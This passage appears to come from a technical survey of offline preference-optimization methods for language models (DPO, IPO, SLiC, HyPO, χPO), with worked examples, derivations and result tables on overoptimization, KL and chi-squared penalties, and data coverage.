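They report that at β = 0.1, IPO chose y₄, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO chose y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to y₁'s 99% win rate against y₂, which counts heavily in log-odds. If y₁ beat y₂ only 75% of the time, its average log-odds would fall from 0.60 to −0.27.

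y₄ comes first on both averages, and y₁ would need to beat y₂ more than 99.6% of the time to overtake y₄ on log-odds. The DPO loss is even less sensitive to how often y₁ beats y₂. When every pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by total wins, so y₄ would stay first even if y₁ always beat y₂. The reported choice of y₁ therefore does not follow from the table if the four responses were sampled equally often, but an uneven sample of comparisons could explain it.

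### How IPO depends on the sampling distribution

Uneven sampling can distort IPO's results too, because its reward is an average over the responses in the data distribution. With the four responses sampled equally and β = 0.1, IPO gives y₄ 78% of the probability and y₁ 12%. If y₂ instead makes up 70% of the data and the others 10% each, y₁ is compared mostly with the response it beats most often. Its average win rate rises to 79%, compared with 73% for y₄, and IPO gives y₁ 65% of the probability and y₄ 33%, even though annotators still prefer y₄ to y₁ three times out of four.

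Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no single data distribution avoids this problem. For any distribution, there are preferences under which one response beats every other head to head but IPO does not rank it first. For each such set of preferences, some distribution does make IPO rank that response first, but choosing that distribution requires some knowledge of what people prefer. For some preferences with a consistent order from best to worst, IPO can rank the best response anywhere except last, depending on the distribution.

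Bradley-Terry preferences are safer because, as Chen and colleagues show, IPO then ranks the responses correctly under any data distribution that gives every response some chance of appearing. But how strongly IPO favors one response over another still depends on the sampling. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 3, 1 and −3. Against the worst response, the best wins 99.8% of the time and the middle one 98.2%. If nearly all of the data come from the worst response, the two good ones have almost the same average win rate, so at β = 0.1 IPO multiplies the odds of the best against the middle one by only 1.2. If nearly all of the data come from the two good responses, IPO multiplies those odds by about 45.

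The minimum of the DPO loss does not change in this example, because the true difference in reward between the two good responses is 2 regardless of how often each appears. This independence from response frequency is an advantage of DPO when there is enough data and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. IPO bounds the reward but loses this independence, so how strongly its KL penalty constrains the model depends on the quality of the other responses in the dataset as well as on β.

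Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. Under a further condition on the preferences, IPO's solution concentrates more on the top responses when the data contain more of the better ones. A developer who improves the responses in a dataset may therefore also weaken the regularization without changing β.

### What keeps margins finite in practice

The argument about certainty applies at the minimum of the DPO loss, and real training runs stop long before they reach it. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so for a single pair with free logits, plain gradient descent takes about 1,000 times as many steps to reach a margin of 10 as a margin of 3. With β = 5 and two responses that start out equally likely, a margin of 3 gives the preferred response only 65% of the probability. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the damage.

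Shared parameters also limit the margins. Suppose 100 prompts each have a concise answer, a detailed answer and one label, and the concise answer wins on 80 of them. Each preference looks certain because it has only one label. But if a model can learn only a single preference for conciseness, it must fit all the labels together, and its loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39, which is correct for an 80% preference. A model that can memorize individual prompts can keep increasing all 100 margins, including the 20 that favor the detailed answer.

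Large networks can memorize their training data over several passes, but the Pythia models declined during the first pass, so this kind of memorization cannot explain their decline. It could make longer runs worse by making the model certain of the labels. That certainty could also arise sooner if a feature such as length predicted every label in the dataset.

A small β lets a model move far from the reference model even when preferences are not near-certain. At β = 0.01, a preference of just 73% requires a difference of 100 between the two log-ratios. So the fact that overoptimization is worst at small β is poor evidence for the near-certainty argument.

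Many theoretical analyses assume that true rewards lie within a fixed range, which means no true preference can be completely certain. If rewards can differ by at most 5, no response beats another more than 99.3% of the time. But the assumption applies only to true preferences, and a response can still win all three of its recorded comparisons. The assumption prevents infinite margins only if the trained model's implicit rewards must also stay within that range. Azar and colleagues suggest that separate reward models partly avoid the problem because developers usually leave them underfitted. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this explanation.

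### Vanishing curvature

Large margins might also do harm by making the loss flat. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) studied the curvature of the DPO loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. The curvature has two terms, with factors of σ(−m) and σ(−m)(1 − σ(−m)), where m is the margin. Both factors shrink towards zero as the margin grows. The second is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. They hypothesize that if the compared responses begin to lose probability early in training, a loss this flat makes the fall hard to reverse.

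*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes a similar saturation when the reference model gives the chosen response a tiny probability. The response's log-ratio can then grow very large, which leaves almost no gradient.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their hypothesis by updating the reference model during training. One version replaces the reference model with the trained model at fixed intervals, which resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature. Another blends a little of the trained model into the reference model at every step. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data and had GPT-4 score the responses for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At the same high KL divergence from the original model, models trained with an updated reference model scored better than those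 trained with ordinary DPO and IPO.

Updating the reference model seems to help, but there are reasons to doubt that curvature explains why. However small the margin, the loss is flat from the start in the direction that lowers the log-probabilities of both compared responses equally. Gorbatovski and colleagues also point out that a smaller β keeps σ(−m) closer to one half, yet overoptimization is worst when β is small.

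The third difficulty is IPO, because only one of the two terms in its curvature shrinks as the margin approaches the target. With free logits, the curvature stays constant throughout training. Gorbatovski and colleagues expect the overall curvature to fall in a real network. Ordinary IPO did get worse at high KL divergence in their experiments, but that result is easier to explain by something other than flatness.

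Their method is also hard to reconcile with the near-certainty argument. For their main comparisons with IPO, they set β to 0.01, which gives a target of 50 for the difference between the log-ratios. Each time they copied the trained model into the reference model, that difference, measured against the original model, could grow by up to another 50. On summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 still preferred the result to ordinary IPO in 52.5% of comparisons and ordinary IPO in 38.2%, with the rest tied. The improvement therefore cannot have come from a tighter limit on the total margin.

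### How well IPO resists overoptimization

If unlimited margins were the main cause of overoptimization, IPO should mostly avoid it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) makes the stronger claim that IPO "resolves issues of over-optimization in DPO", on the grounds that IPO's bounded preferences cannot dominate the KL term as DPO's implicit reward can.

In their Pythia experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO and SLiC and generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. But only the largest IPO model mostly avoided the decline in performance.

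IPO has a lower KL divergence than DPO at a given β partly because of how the two losses are defined. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues used, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. So comparing win rates at equal KL divergence is fairer than comparing them at equal β.

SLiC performed much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, gives no reason to widen a margin beyond 1. If DPO's main problem were that its loss always rewards a wider margin, SLiC should have shared IPO's advantage. When updates on other pairs carry a margin past 1, IPO's loss pulls it back, but SLiC's does not. That pull may matter more than the finite target, although the two losses also differ in how strongly they widen a margin before it reaches 1.

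IPO's resistance does not always make it better than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues compare the two on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, using published scores for ordinary DPO and IPO.

| Starting model and benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 8.5 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| Base model, Arena-Hard | 3.2 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
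| Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 24.9 | 40.3 | 35.6 |
| Instruct model, Arena-Hard | 19.1 | 32.6 | 30.5 |

DPO scores higher in three of the four rows. These are results from single finished models, so they give little evidence of how quickly quality would fall with more training. But they show that an unbounded reward does not necessarily ruin a model in an ordinary training run.

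IPO's target is finite but can still be very large. At β = 0.01, it is 50, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Meeting the target also does not stop probability from moving to responses outside the data, as happened with model C in the earlier three-response example.

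## Why a penalty computed on the dataset does not bound the model's drift

IPO limits how far apart the log-ratios of two compared responses can move. The objective from which IPO and DPO derive instead penalizes the KL divergence, which is an average over the responses the trained model generates. Estimating that average requires sampling from the model throughout training, and offline methods use less compute largely because they skip this step. They can penalize drift only on the responses in the dataset, which is a much weaker constraint.

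### The closeness that an offline loss enforces

As before, let h be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the margin is βh. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, expand the loss around h = 0, where training starts:

average of g(βh) ≈ g(0) + g′(0) β × (average of h) + ½ g″(0) β² × (average of h²)

The averages are over pairs from the data distribution. Since g′(0) is negative, the second term lowers the loss when the model favors chosen responses. The third term is lowest when h is zero for every pair, and it penalizes any change in the relative log-ratios of two responses, regardless of which was chosen. Near the start of training, this term is the only part of the loss that resembles a KL penalty.

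The expansion is exact for IPO, where each pair contributes 1 − 2βh + β²h². For DPO, it gives 0.69 − βh/2 + β²h²/8. Relative to the linear term, which rewards favoring chosen responses, DPO's squared term is half as large as IPO's, so early in training DPO behaves like IPO with β cut in half. SLiC's loss is a straight line until the margin reaches 1, so it has no squared term early in training.

The approximation that gives DPO's loss a squared term also becomes inaccurate as the margin grows. At a margin of 1, it gives a loss of 0.32, close to the true 0.31. At a margin of 5, the approximation has risen to 1.32, while the true loss has fallen to 0.007.

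### The same penalty on different samples

Write a(y) for the log-ratio of a response. The gradient of the KL divergence is the average of a(y) ∇log π_θ(y) over the model's own outputs. For a pair y and y′, the gradient of ½h² is

( a(y) − a(y′) ) × ( ∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y′) )

If y and y′ are independent samples from the trained model, the cross terms average to zero because probabilities sum to one, which makes ∇log π_θ average to zero. This leaves twice the KL gradient. (Tang and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which does not affect the argument.) The KL penalty and the offline loss can therefore have the same effect on a given pair of responses, but they are applied to different pairs.

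This makes little difference while the model stays close to the reference model. In that case, if the data also come from the reference model, the KL divergence is about a quarter of the average of h². Now suppose the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ just under 50% each and y₃ 0.1%, and training moves the model to 25%, 25% and 50%. Only one pair in 500 from the data distribution compares y₃ with another response, so the average of h² is just 0.095. A quarter of that is 0.024, but the KL divergence is 2.76, more than a hundred times as large.

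When y₃ is missing from the data, the move does not change the squared term, so models A, B and C in the earlier IPO example all have the same penalty.

Tang and colleagues give another example, in which the reference model is a mixture of three bell curves and the trained model is a copy of it shifted sideways. The squared penalty and the KL divergence are both zero when the shift is zero. But the squared penalty, computed on data concentrated at three other points, also has local minima at large shifts, so lowering it step by step need not lower the KL divergence. The example is contrived, and real training starts at zero shift, near which reducing either penalty reduces the shift.

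Tang and colleagues also measured the squared term and the KL divergence in a T5 language model with 700 million parameters as it trained on summarization. With a large β, the two rose together. With a small β, the squared term grew quickly and was only weakly related to the KL divergence. Where the two were well correlated, the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 30, while half the average of h² went from about 0.03 to 3. Both ranges span a factor of 100, although Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as far more variable. The KL divergence was about ten times as large as half the average of h², whereas the quarter rule predicts that it should be half as large. The penalty on the dataset thus understated the drift by a factor of roughly 20, even where the two were well correlated.

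In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues compared six losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge quality. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, peaking at a similar level and a similar KL divergence. The choice of loss affected the typical KL divergence only when β was large. This fits the expansion, because a small β lets the model leave the region where the squared term restrains it.

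### Accurate on the data, infinitely far away

Song and colleagues use this weakness to formally separate offline methods from reinforcement learning, based on two versions of coverage. Global coverage requires a constant C such that no model can give any response more than C times its reference probability. Since a model could put all its probability on a single response, C must be at least one divided by the smallest reference probability. Local coverage requires such a constant only for models within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

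Their Proposition 4.1, which concerns DPO, assumes that the data come from the reference model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the trained model's implicit reward is accurate on the data. Accurate here means that, after adding a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward's average squared error on responses from the reference model is at most ε. If global coverage fails, some model that meets these conditions still has infinite KL divergence from the reference model, so its score on the original objective is minus infinity.

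The proof uses three responses, with y₃ having a reference probability of zero. The ideal model divides all its probability between y₁ and y₂. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, lowering the implicit rewards of both by √ε multiplies their probabilities by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and leaves 9.5% for y₃. With β = 0.01, y₃ gets 63%. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because it contains the logarithm of y₃'s new probability divided by its reference probability of zero.

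The margin between y₁ and y₂ stays exactly right, so this is the freedom that the null-space argument describes. Some earlier counterexamples required either a preference that holds with certainty or a large error on the data, but Song and colleagues show that the failure needs neither.

Proposition 4.2 gives the same result for IPO, even if the model minimizes the loss over the whole data distribution. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ 50% each, and y₃ can gain probability as in the earlier IPO example. Song and colleagues give a slightly wrong ratio for the trained probabilities of y₁ and y₂. They set the log of the ratio to p/β, where p is the chance that y₁ beats y₂, but this would favor y₁ even in a tie. Counting each pair in both orders gives (2p − 1)/(2β) instead, and the proof works with either value.

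Reinforcement learning avoids this result if its reward model is bounded. Lemma 4.1 supposes that every score lies between −R′ and R′. The optimal model is then π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and its KL divergence is

(average of r/β over the model's outputs) − log Z

The average is at most R′/β. Since no score is below −R′, log Z is at least −R′/β. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed 2R′/β, which is 20 if R′ = 1 and β = 0.1.

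With this limit, local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues bound its shortfall from the best possible score by a multiple of the local constant times the square root of the reward model's error, while the matching bound for DPO uses the global constant. They concede that a reward model with unlimited scores could fail as DPO does, but argue that developers routinely clip or normalize a separate reward model's scores, while nothing comparable limits the implicit reward.

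### When the probability is tiny instead of zero

Both propositions show only that a bad model exists among those that fit the data, not that training finds it. They also require a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces.

Without exact zeros in the reference model's probabilities, the KL divergence is finite and global coverage holds, but the coverage constant can be very large. If the reference model gives each token of some 50-token response a probability of one in a thousand, the constant is at least 10^150, and a guarantee proportional to it is too weak to be useful. A model that always gave this response would have a KL divergence of 345 from the reference model.

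The basic failure can also still occur. Suppose all responses are equally good, and the reference model gives y₃ with a probability of one in a million. Consider a model that gives y₃ 99% of the time and keeps the other responses in their original proportions. At β = 0.1, its implicit reward for y₃ is 1.84 too high relative to the others. But only two pairs in a million include y₃, so the average squared error in the margins is below 0.00001, even though the model rarely writes what the reference model would have written and its KL divergence from the reference model is 13.6.

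The contrast with reinforcement learning is weaker here, because a reward model with scores between −1 and 1 could lead to the same failure by scoring y₃ at 0.92 and everything else at −0.92. The optimum for that reward is exactly the model just described, and its KL divergence of 13.6 is well within the limit of 20. Bounded rewards keep the KL divergence finite, but it can still be large enough to ruin the model.

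An offline method could instead penalize the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this because its stored data come from the reference model, so the penalty needs no new samples. The penalty would grow if the reference model's usual responses all became less likely together, but it depends little on where the lost probability goes. In the one-in-a-million example it is about 4.6, and it would be almost the same if y₃ had started at one in a billion.

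DPO does not keep the forward divergence small either. In an appendix, Song and colleagues prove this without relying on zero probabilities. They consider a response with a reference probability of 1/n⁴ whose reward the model overestimates by n. With n = 10, the average squared error is 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the forward KL divergence is about 91.

Online learning can also need fewer comparisons than offline learning even when every response has positive probability. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies softmax models whose logits depend linearly on features. It compares learning from a fixed set of comparisons with a version of DPO that repeatedly samples from the current model and has the new pairs labeled. In the worst case, the offline learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², where C is a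 coverage constant and ε is the target error in the parameters. The online version needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R limits how far the parameters can be from their target. With R = 7, C = 1,100 and ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs 110,000 comparisons and the online version about 5,000, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors.

The online learner does better because each round of samples covers the target more fully than the last. But it also receives new labels, so the theorem is evidence that fresh comparisons help and does not apply to a KL penalty on unlabeled samples.

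### Penalizing drift on the model's own outputs

Song and colleagues tested their diagnosis with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on pairs from the dataset, samples new responses from the current model, and adds a KL penalty estimated on those samples, which need no labels.

For each prompt, HyPO samples two responses from the model and uses each one's log-ratio as the baseline for the other. The resulting update is half the gradient of ½h². HyPO therefore adds the same squared penalty that Tang and colleagues found inside offline losses, but computes it on the model's own responses instead of those in the dataset.

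The main experiment trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summarization data for one epoch, with three random seeds and β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | KL divergence | Win rate | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% | 0.16 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% | 0.37 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% | 2.43 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% | 2.51 |

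HyPO's KL divergence from the reference model was 40% lower than DPO's at 1.4B and 29% lower at 2.8B. Its gain in win rate is clearer at 2.8B, since the gain at 1.4B is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds. HyPO also kept the 2.8B model closer to the reference model than DPO did when Song and colleagues trained it for five epochs.

These results fit the diagnosis, but stronger regularization could also explain them. HyPO adds a penalty to DPO, so it regularizes more strongly overall, and a larger β might have reduced DPO's drift just as well. Song and colleagues report no other values of β and no comparison at equal KL divergence. A better control would have added the same squared penalty on pairs from the dataset. If that had not helped, the source of the samples would be the likely reason for HyPO's advantage.

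At the experiment's β of 0.05, the limit in Lemma 4.1 is 40R′. The reward model gave the 2.8B HyPO summaries an average score of 2.51, so R′ must be at least 2.51 and the limit at least 100. DPO's divergence of 69 is well below the limit the lemma would set for reinforcement learning, so the lemma cannot explain why DPO did poorly here.

On general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with HyPO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 30.7, compared with 28.4 for DPO. HyPO also penalized length in that experiment, so the KL term may not account for the whole gain. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still produced worse summaries than PPO and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

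Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, extend the theory to models that give every response a positive probability. They use the local coverage constant to bound how far a model within a set KL limit falls short of the best model within that limit, but note that the KL limit does not itself keep this constant small. In experiments, they applied an update that tests small random changes to the weights of DPO models, taking smaller steps when the model's own samples showed too much drift. The smaller steps raised length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1.2 points for a Qwen3 model, 0.4 for a Llama 3.2 model and 2.1 for a Gemma 3 model. But the samples affected only the size of each step, and smaller steps might have helped even without the drift check.

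### Reweighting the dataset

Importance sampling offers a way to estimate an average over the trained model's outputs without generating any. It gives more weight to stored responses that the trained model now favors and less to those it has abandoned. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* multiplies the loss on each pair by

w = ( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) × ( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

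and caps the weight so that a few pairs cannot dominate. If the data come from the reference model, and both models give positive probability to the same responses, the weighted squared term has the same gradient as the KL divergence, up to a constant factor.

The paper checks this in a problem with four responses, all of which the reference model covers. As β falls, the gradient of the unweighted squared term aligns less with the KL gradient and can even point the opposite way. The gradient of the weighted term stays aligned at every β. But no weighting can make the penalty include a response that is missing from the dataset.

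The paper also argues that the ordinary squared term pushes probability out of the dataset, because one part of its gradient makes all the stored responses less likely. But the other part contains an equal and opposite push that cancels this effect. The squared term depends only on differences between log-ratios, so it neither causes nor resists a fall common to all of them.

In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained for two epochs on summaries labeled by a larger reward model. At β = 0.01, most earlier methods overoptimized after 30% to 40% of the data, but with the weighted version of DPO, the model stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30 and its quality did not decline.

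A better KL penalty is one possible reason, but the weights multiply the whole loss, including the part that favors chosen responses. If both responses in a pair become a tenth as likely as they were, the pair's weight falls to 1/100 and it has almost no effect on the model. The paper found that the average ratio of trained to reference probability did fall during training, and it compares the effect to early stopping. Training may have stalled because the weights shrank the loss, rather than because a KL penalty constrained the model.

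Other results suggest that the method does more than restrain drift. At β = 0.1, the weighted version moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still won more comparisons. Among the caps tested on the weights, the one with the best win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL divergence.

The paper blames the penalty rather than coverage, partly because a 2024 comparison of online and offline methods, also led by Tang, found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained why online methods did better. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a penalty computed on the dataset fails only where the trained model's outputs are rare or missing in the data.

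## Why a bounded KL divergence still permits large errors on rare responses

Huang and colleagues argue that a model could still overoptimize even if a developer enforced the KL penalty exactly on the model's own outputs, removing the drift that offline losses don't prevent. A response that is rare under the reference model is also rare in data sampled from it, so its estimated reward may be badly wrong. Yet making that response common adds little KL divergence. They propose adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when a rare response becomes common.

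### How reward errors reach the model's outputs

Write z(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) for the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. The coverage coefficient of a model is the average of this factor over the model's own outputs:

C = Σ_y π(y|x) z(y)

The concentrability coefficient C equals 1 for the reference model and grows as a model puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely produces. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence so that it equals (C − 1)/2, so penalizing either quantity also penalizes the other.

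The coefficient C limits how large the average error in the estimated reward can be over the trained model's outputs. Let e(y) be the error for response y, and let ε² be the average of e² over the reference model's outputs. The average of |e(y)| over the trained model's outputs equals the average of z(y)|e(y)| over the reference model's outputs, which is at most ε√C by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The paper states this bound for errors in reward differences, since comparisons determine only those. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the same factor for separate reward models and splits it into one part for a change in the prompts and another for a change in the responses.

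For example, suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the estimate is right for every response except one, which it overestimates by 1. The reference model produces that response once in 10,000 attempts, so ε² is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01. If training raises the response's probability to 50%, the average error becomes 0.5, even though the KL divergence is only 3.9. The coverage coefficient C is then 2,500, so ε√C is also 0.5 and the error equals the limit.

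| Reference probability of a response that training raises to 50% | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Between the last two rows, the coverage coefficient grows a hundredfold and the possible error tenfold, while the KL divergence rises by only 2.3.

### Exponential and linear growth

The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest factor is at most e^(R/β) times the smallest. The factors average to 1 under the reference model, so the smallest is at most 1, and no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(R/β).

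χPO, the variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues built on this idea, keeps the KL penalty and adds a chi-squared penalty with the same weight. At the optimum,

z(y) + log z(y) = r(x, y)/β − a constant for the prompt

The combined penalty limits the difference in z between two responses, as well as the difference in log z, to at most R/β, so no z can exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty allows a factor of about 22,000, while the combined penalty allows 11. χPO modifies DPO by replacing log z with z + log z in the loss and clipping extreme margins.

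In the one-in-10,000 example, overrating the response adds about 0.5 to the model's estimated score. At β = 0.01, the KL penalty for raising the response's probability to 50% is only 0.04, so the change looks worthwhile. The chi-squared penalty is 12.5, far more than the apparent gain. More generally, the possible overestimate grows with √C but the chi-squared penalty grows with C, so the penalty eventually exceeds the overestimate. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, errors can add at most about 0.05 to the score after subtracting the chi-squared penalty, and they can't produce a net gain once C exceeds about 400.

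The problem is worse if estimated rewards have no upper limit. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.08, but if a reward model scores that response 1,000 points above the rest, the average score rises by 10. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies this failure, which earlier work named "catastrophic Goodhart". It proves that a family of Rényi penalties, which includes the chi-squared penalty, prevents unlimited growth in the estimated reward if very high scores are rare enough. With a pure chi-squared penalty, a response's z rises linearly with its reward above some threshold, and responses below the threshold get zero probability.

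### Single-policy and all-policy guarantees

Theorists call a model that chooses responses a policy. A typical guarantee limits how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of a comparison policy, given the number of labeled pairs. In an all-policy guarantee, this limit depends on the worst coverage coefficient among all the policies that training could produce, while in a single-policy guarantee it depends only on the comparison policy's coverage coefficient.

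The difference is large for language models. A policy that always gives a response the reference model produces half the time has a coverage coefficient of 2. A method with a single-policy guarantee needs only a modest amount of data to do nearly as well as that policy, even if other policies have coefficients in the millions. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, so the method should also never do much worse than the reference model.

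Methods usually get such guarantees through pessimism, judging each candidate by the least favorable rewards that fit the data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proved that an algorithm can compete with any target policy that the data cover. Huang and colleagues consider the earlier general algorithms impractical for language models. They prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO, whereas the known guarantees for DPO are all-policy. To come within δ of a comparison policy's reward, χPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/δ².

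That guarantee weakens quickly as the reward range grows. Its error bound includes a factor of e^(2R), which is 7.4 when rewards range up to 1 and about 22,000 when they range up to 5. The factor grows this fast because, when one response almost always beats another, the labels contain little information about how much better it is. The best β also depends on the comparison policy's coverage coefficient and the reward range, neither of which a developer would normally know.

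### Four responses and ten comparisons

Huang and colleagues illustrate the argument with one prompt and four responses. The true reward is 1 for the good response, 0.5 for the safe one, and 0 for the bad and useless ones. The reference model gives the safe response 50% of the time, the useless one 40%, and the good and bad ones 5% each. The learner considers just two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses.

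Ten comparisons contain 20 sampled responses, and there is a 12% chance that neither the good nor the bad response is among them, in which case the two reward functions fit the data equally well. Suppose the learner picks the wrong reward function and sets β to 0.217, which is 1/(2 log 10). Before rescaling, DPO then multiplies the safe response's probability by e^(0.5/β) = 10 and the bad one's by e^(1/β) = 100. The safe and bad responses each end up with a weight of 5, the good one with 0.05, and the useless one with 0.4. Dividing these weights by their total, 10.45, gives the second row of the table.

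| Model | Safe | Good | Bad | Useless | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.217 | 48% | 0.5% | 48% | 4% | 0.24 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.217 | 69% | 2% | 15% | 15% | 0.36 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 72% | 0.2% | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

Always giving the safe response would earn 0.5. DPO does worse than the reference model at both settings, even though it exactly optimizes the KL-regularized objective for its estimated reward. χPO uses the same wrong reward and also makes the bad response more likely, but it still improves on the reference model.

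Under DPO, the safe and useless responses, the only two that could appear in the data, both lose probability. Huang and colleagues point out that likelihood displacement can therefore occur when a restricted set of reward functions leads the model to assign a high reward to a response it has never seen.

### Why a larger β costs improvement

A larger β would keep DPO from favoring the bad response, but also from favoring the safe one. In the unlucky case, DPO's expected reward peaks at about 0.34 near β = 0.55 and then falls towards the reference model's 0.30. This peak is only slightly below χPO's 0.36, so the one-prompt example doesn't show that DPO fails at every β.

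The appendix adds a second prompt for that purpose. Only the safe response to this prompt has any value, but its reward is just 0.15, and the reference model gives it half the time. At β = 0.217, DPO raises the safe response's probability to only two thirds, and a larger β raises it less. The developer must use one β for both prompts, and a β small enough to exploit the small advantage on the second prompt lets the bad response dominate on the first.

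Huang and colleagues extend the argument to n comparisons by making the good and bad responses rarer, and the small advantage smaller, as n grows. DPO's shortfall then decreases no faster than 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO. Going from 10 to 10,000 comparisons would divide 1/log n by 4 and 1/√n by about 32. These are worst-case rates over a series of different problems, so they do not predict how DPO would improve with more data on one task.

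The chi-squared penalty also limits how much χPO can increase the probability of good responses. If good responses make up 1% of the reference model's outputs, χPO with R = 1 and β = 0.1 can raise their total probability to at most 11%, even when the estimated reward is perfect. If the other responses are worthless, DPO at the same β would raise it above 99%. Lowering β raises χPO's limit, but it does so for bad responses too.

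### Missing information or a poor algorithm?

Huang and colleagues conclude that, at least when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, overoptimization happens because existing algorithms use the data poorly, not because the dataset lacks information that any algorithm would need to prevent it. In the unlucky case, no method could identify which of the two unseen responses is good, but this missing information only limits how much the model can improve and doesn't force it to become worse. The result matters because χPO can approach the best well-covered policy as data accumulate, whereas leaving the reference model unchanged would only avoid a decline.

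If preferences can be cyclic, the goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats, and checking this requires comparing it with policies that the data may not cover. Huang and colleagues prove that a single-policy guarantee is impossible in this setting. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences and show that every algorithm must do badly on at least one, even though both have a well-covered solution.

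The four-response example also depends on the tie going the wrong way, because Huang and colleagues let an adversary choose between the two reward functions. If a fair coin decided instead, DPO's expected reward in the unlucky case would average 0.48 at β = 0.217 and 0.50 at β = 0.1, and χPO's would average 0.43 and 0.49. DPO gains as much when the tie goes the right way as it loses when it goes the wrong way. χPO protects against the bad outcome here, but its average reward is lower.

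Having only two reward functions makes the bad outcome more severe, because each gives one of the unseen responses a very high reward. A learner that could also consider giving both responses a middling reward would have no reason to be so confident that one is excellent. Neural networks are not limited to two reward functions, but they can still overrate unseen responses through shared features, as in the earlier example with helpfulness and length. Chance labels on rare responses in real datasets can also mislead the learner.

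The guarantee also assumes that the compared responses come from the reference model. If they come from another distribution μ, the relevant growth factor is π/μ, but χPO limits π/π_ref. Suppose a response has a 5% probability under the reference model but never appears in the dataset. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, χPO's limit would still allow its probability to reach 55%, however poor the response is. Barla and colleagues note that developers often cannot compute μ, so they cannot just substitute it for π_ref.

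### Testing χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared DPO and χPO on the TL;DR summarization task, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the results against the dataset's own summaries. The table shows the average win rates over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
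| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

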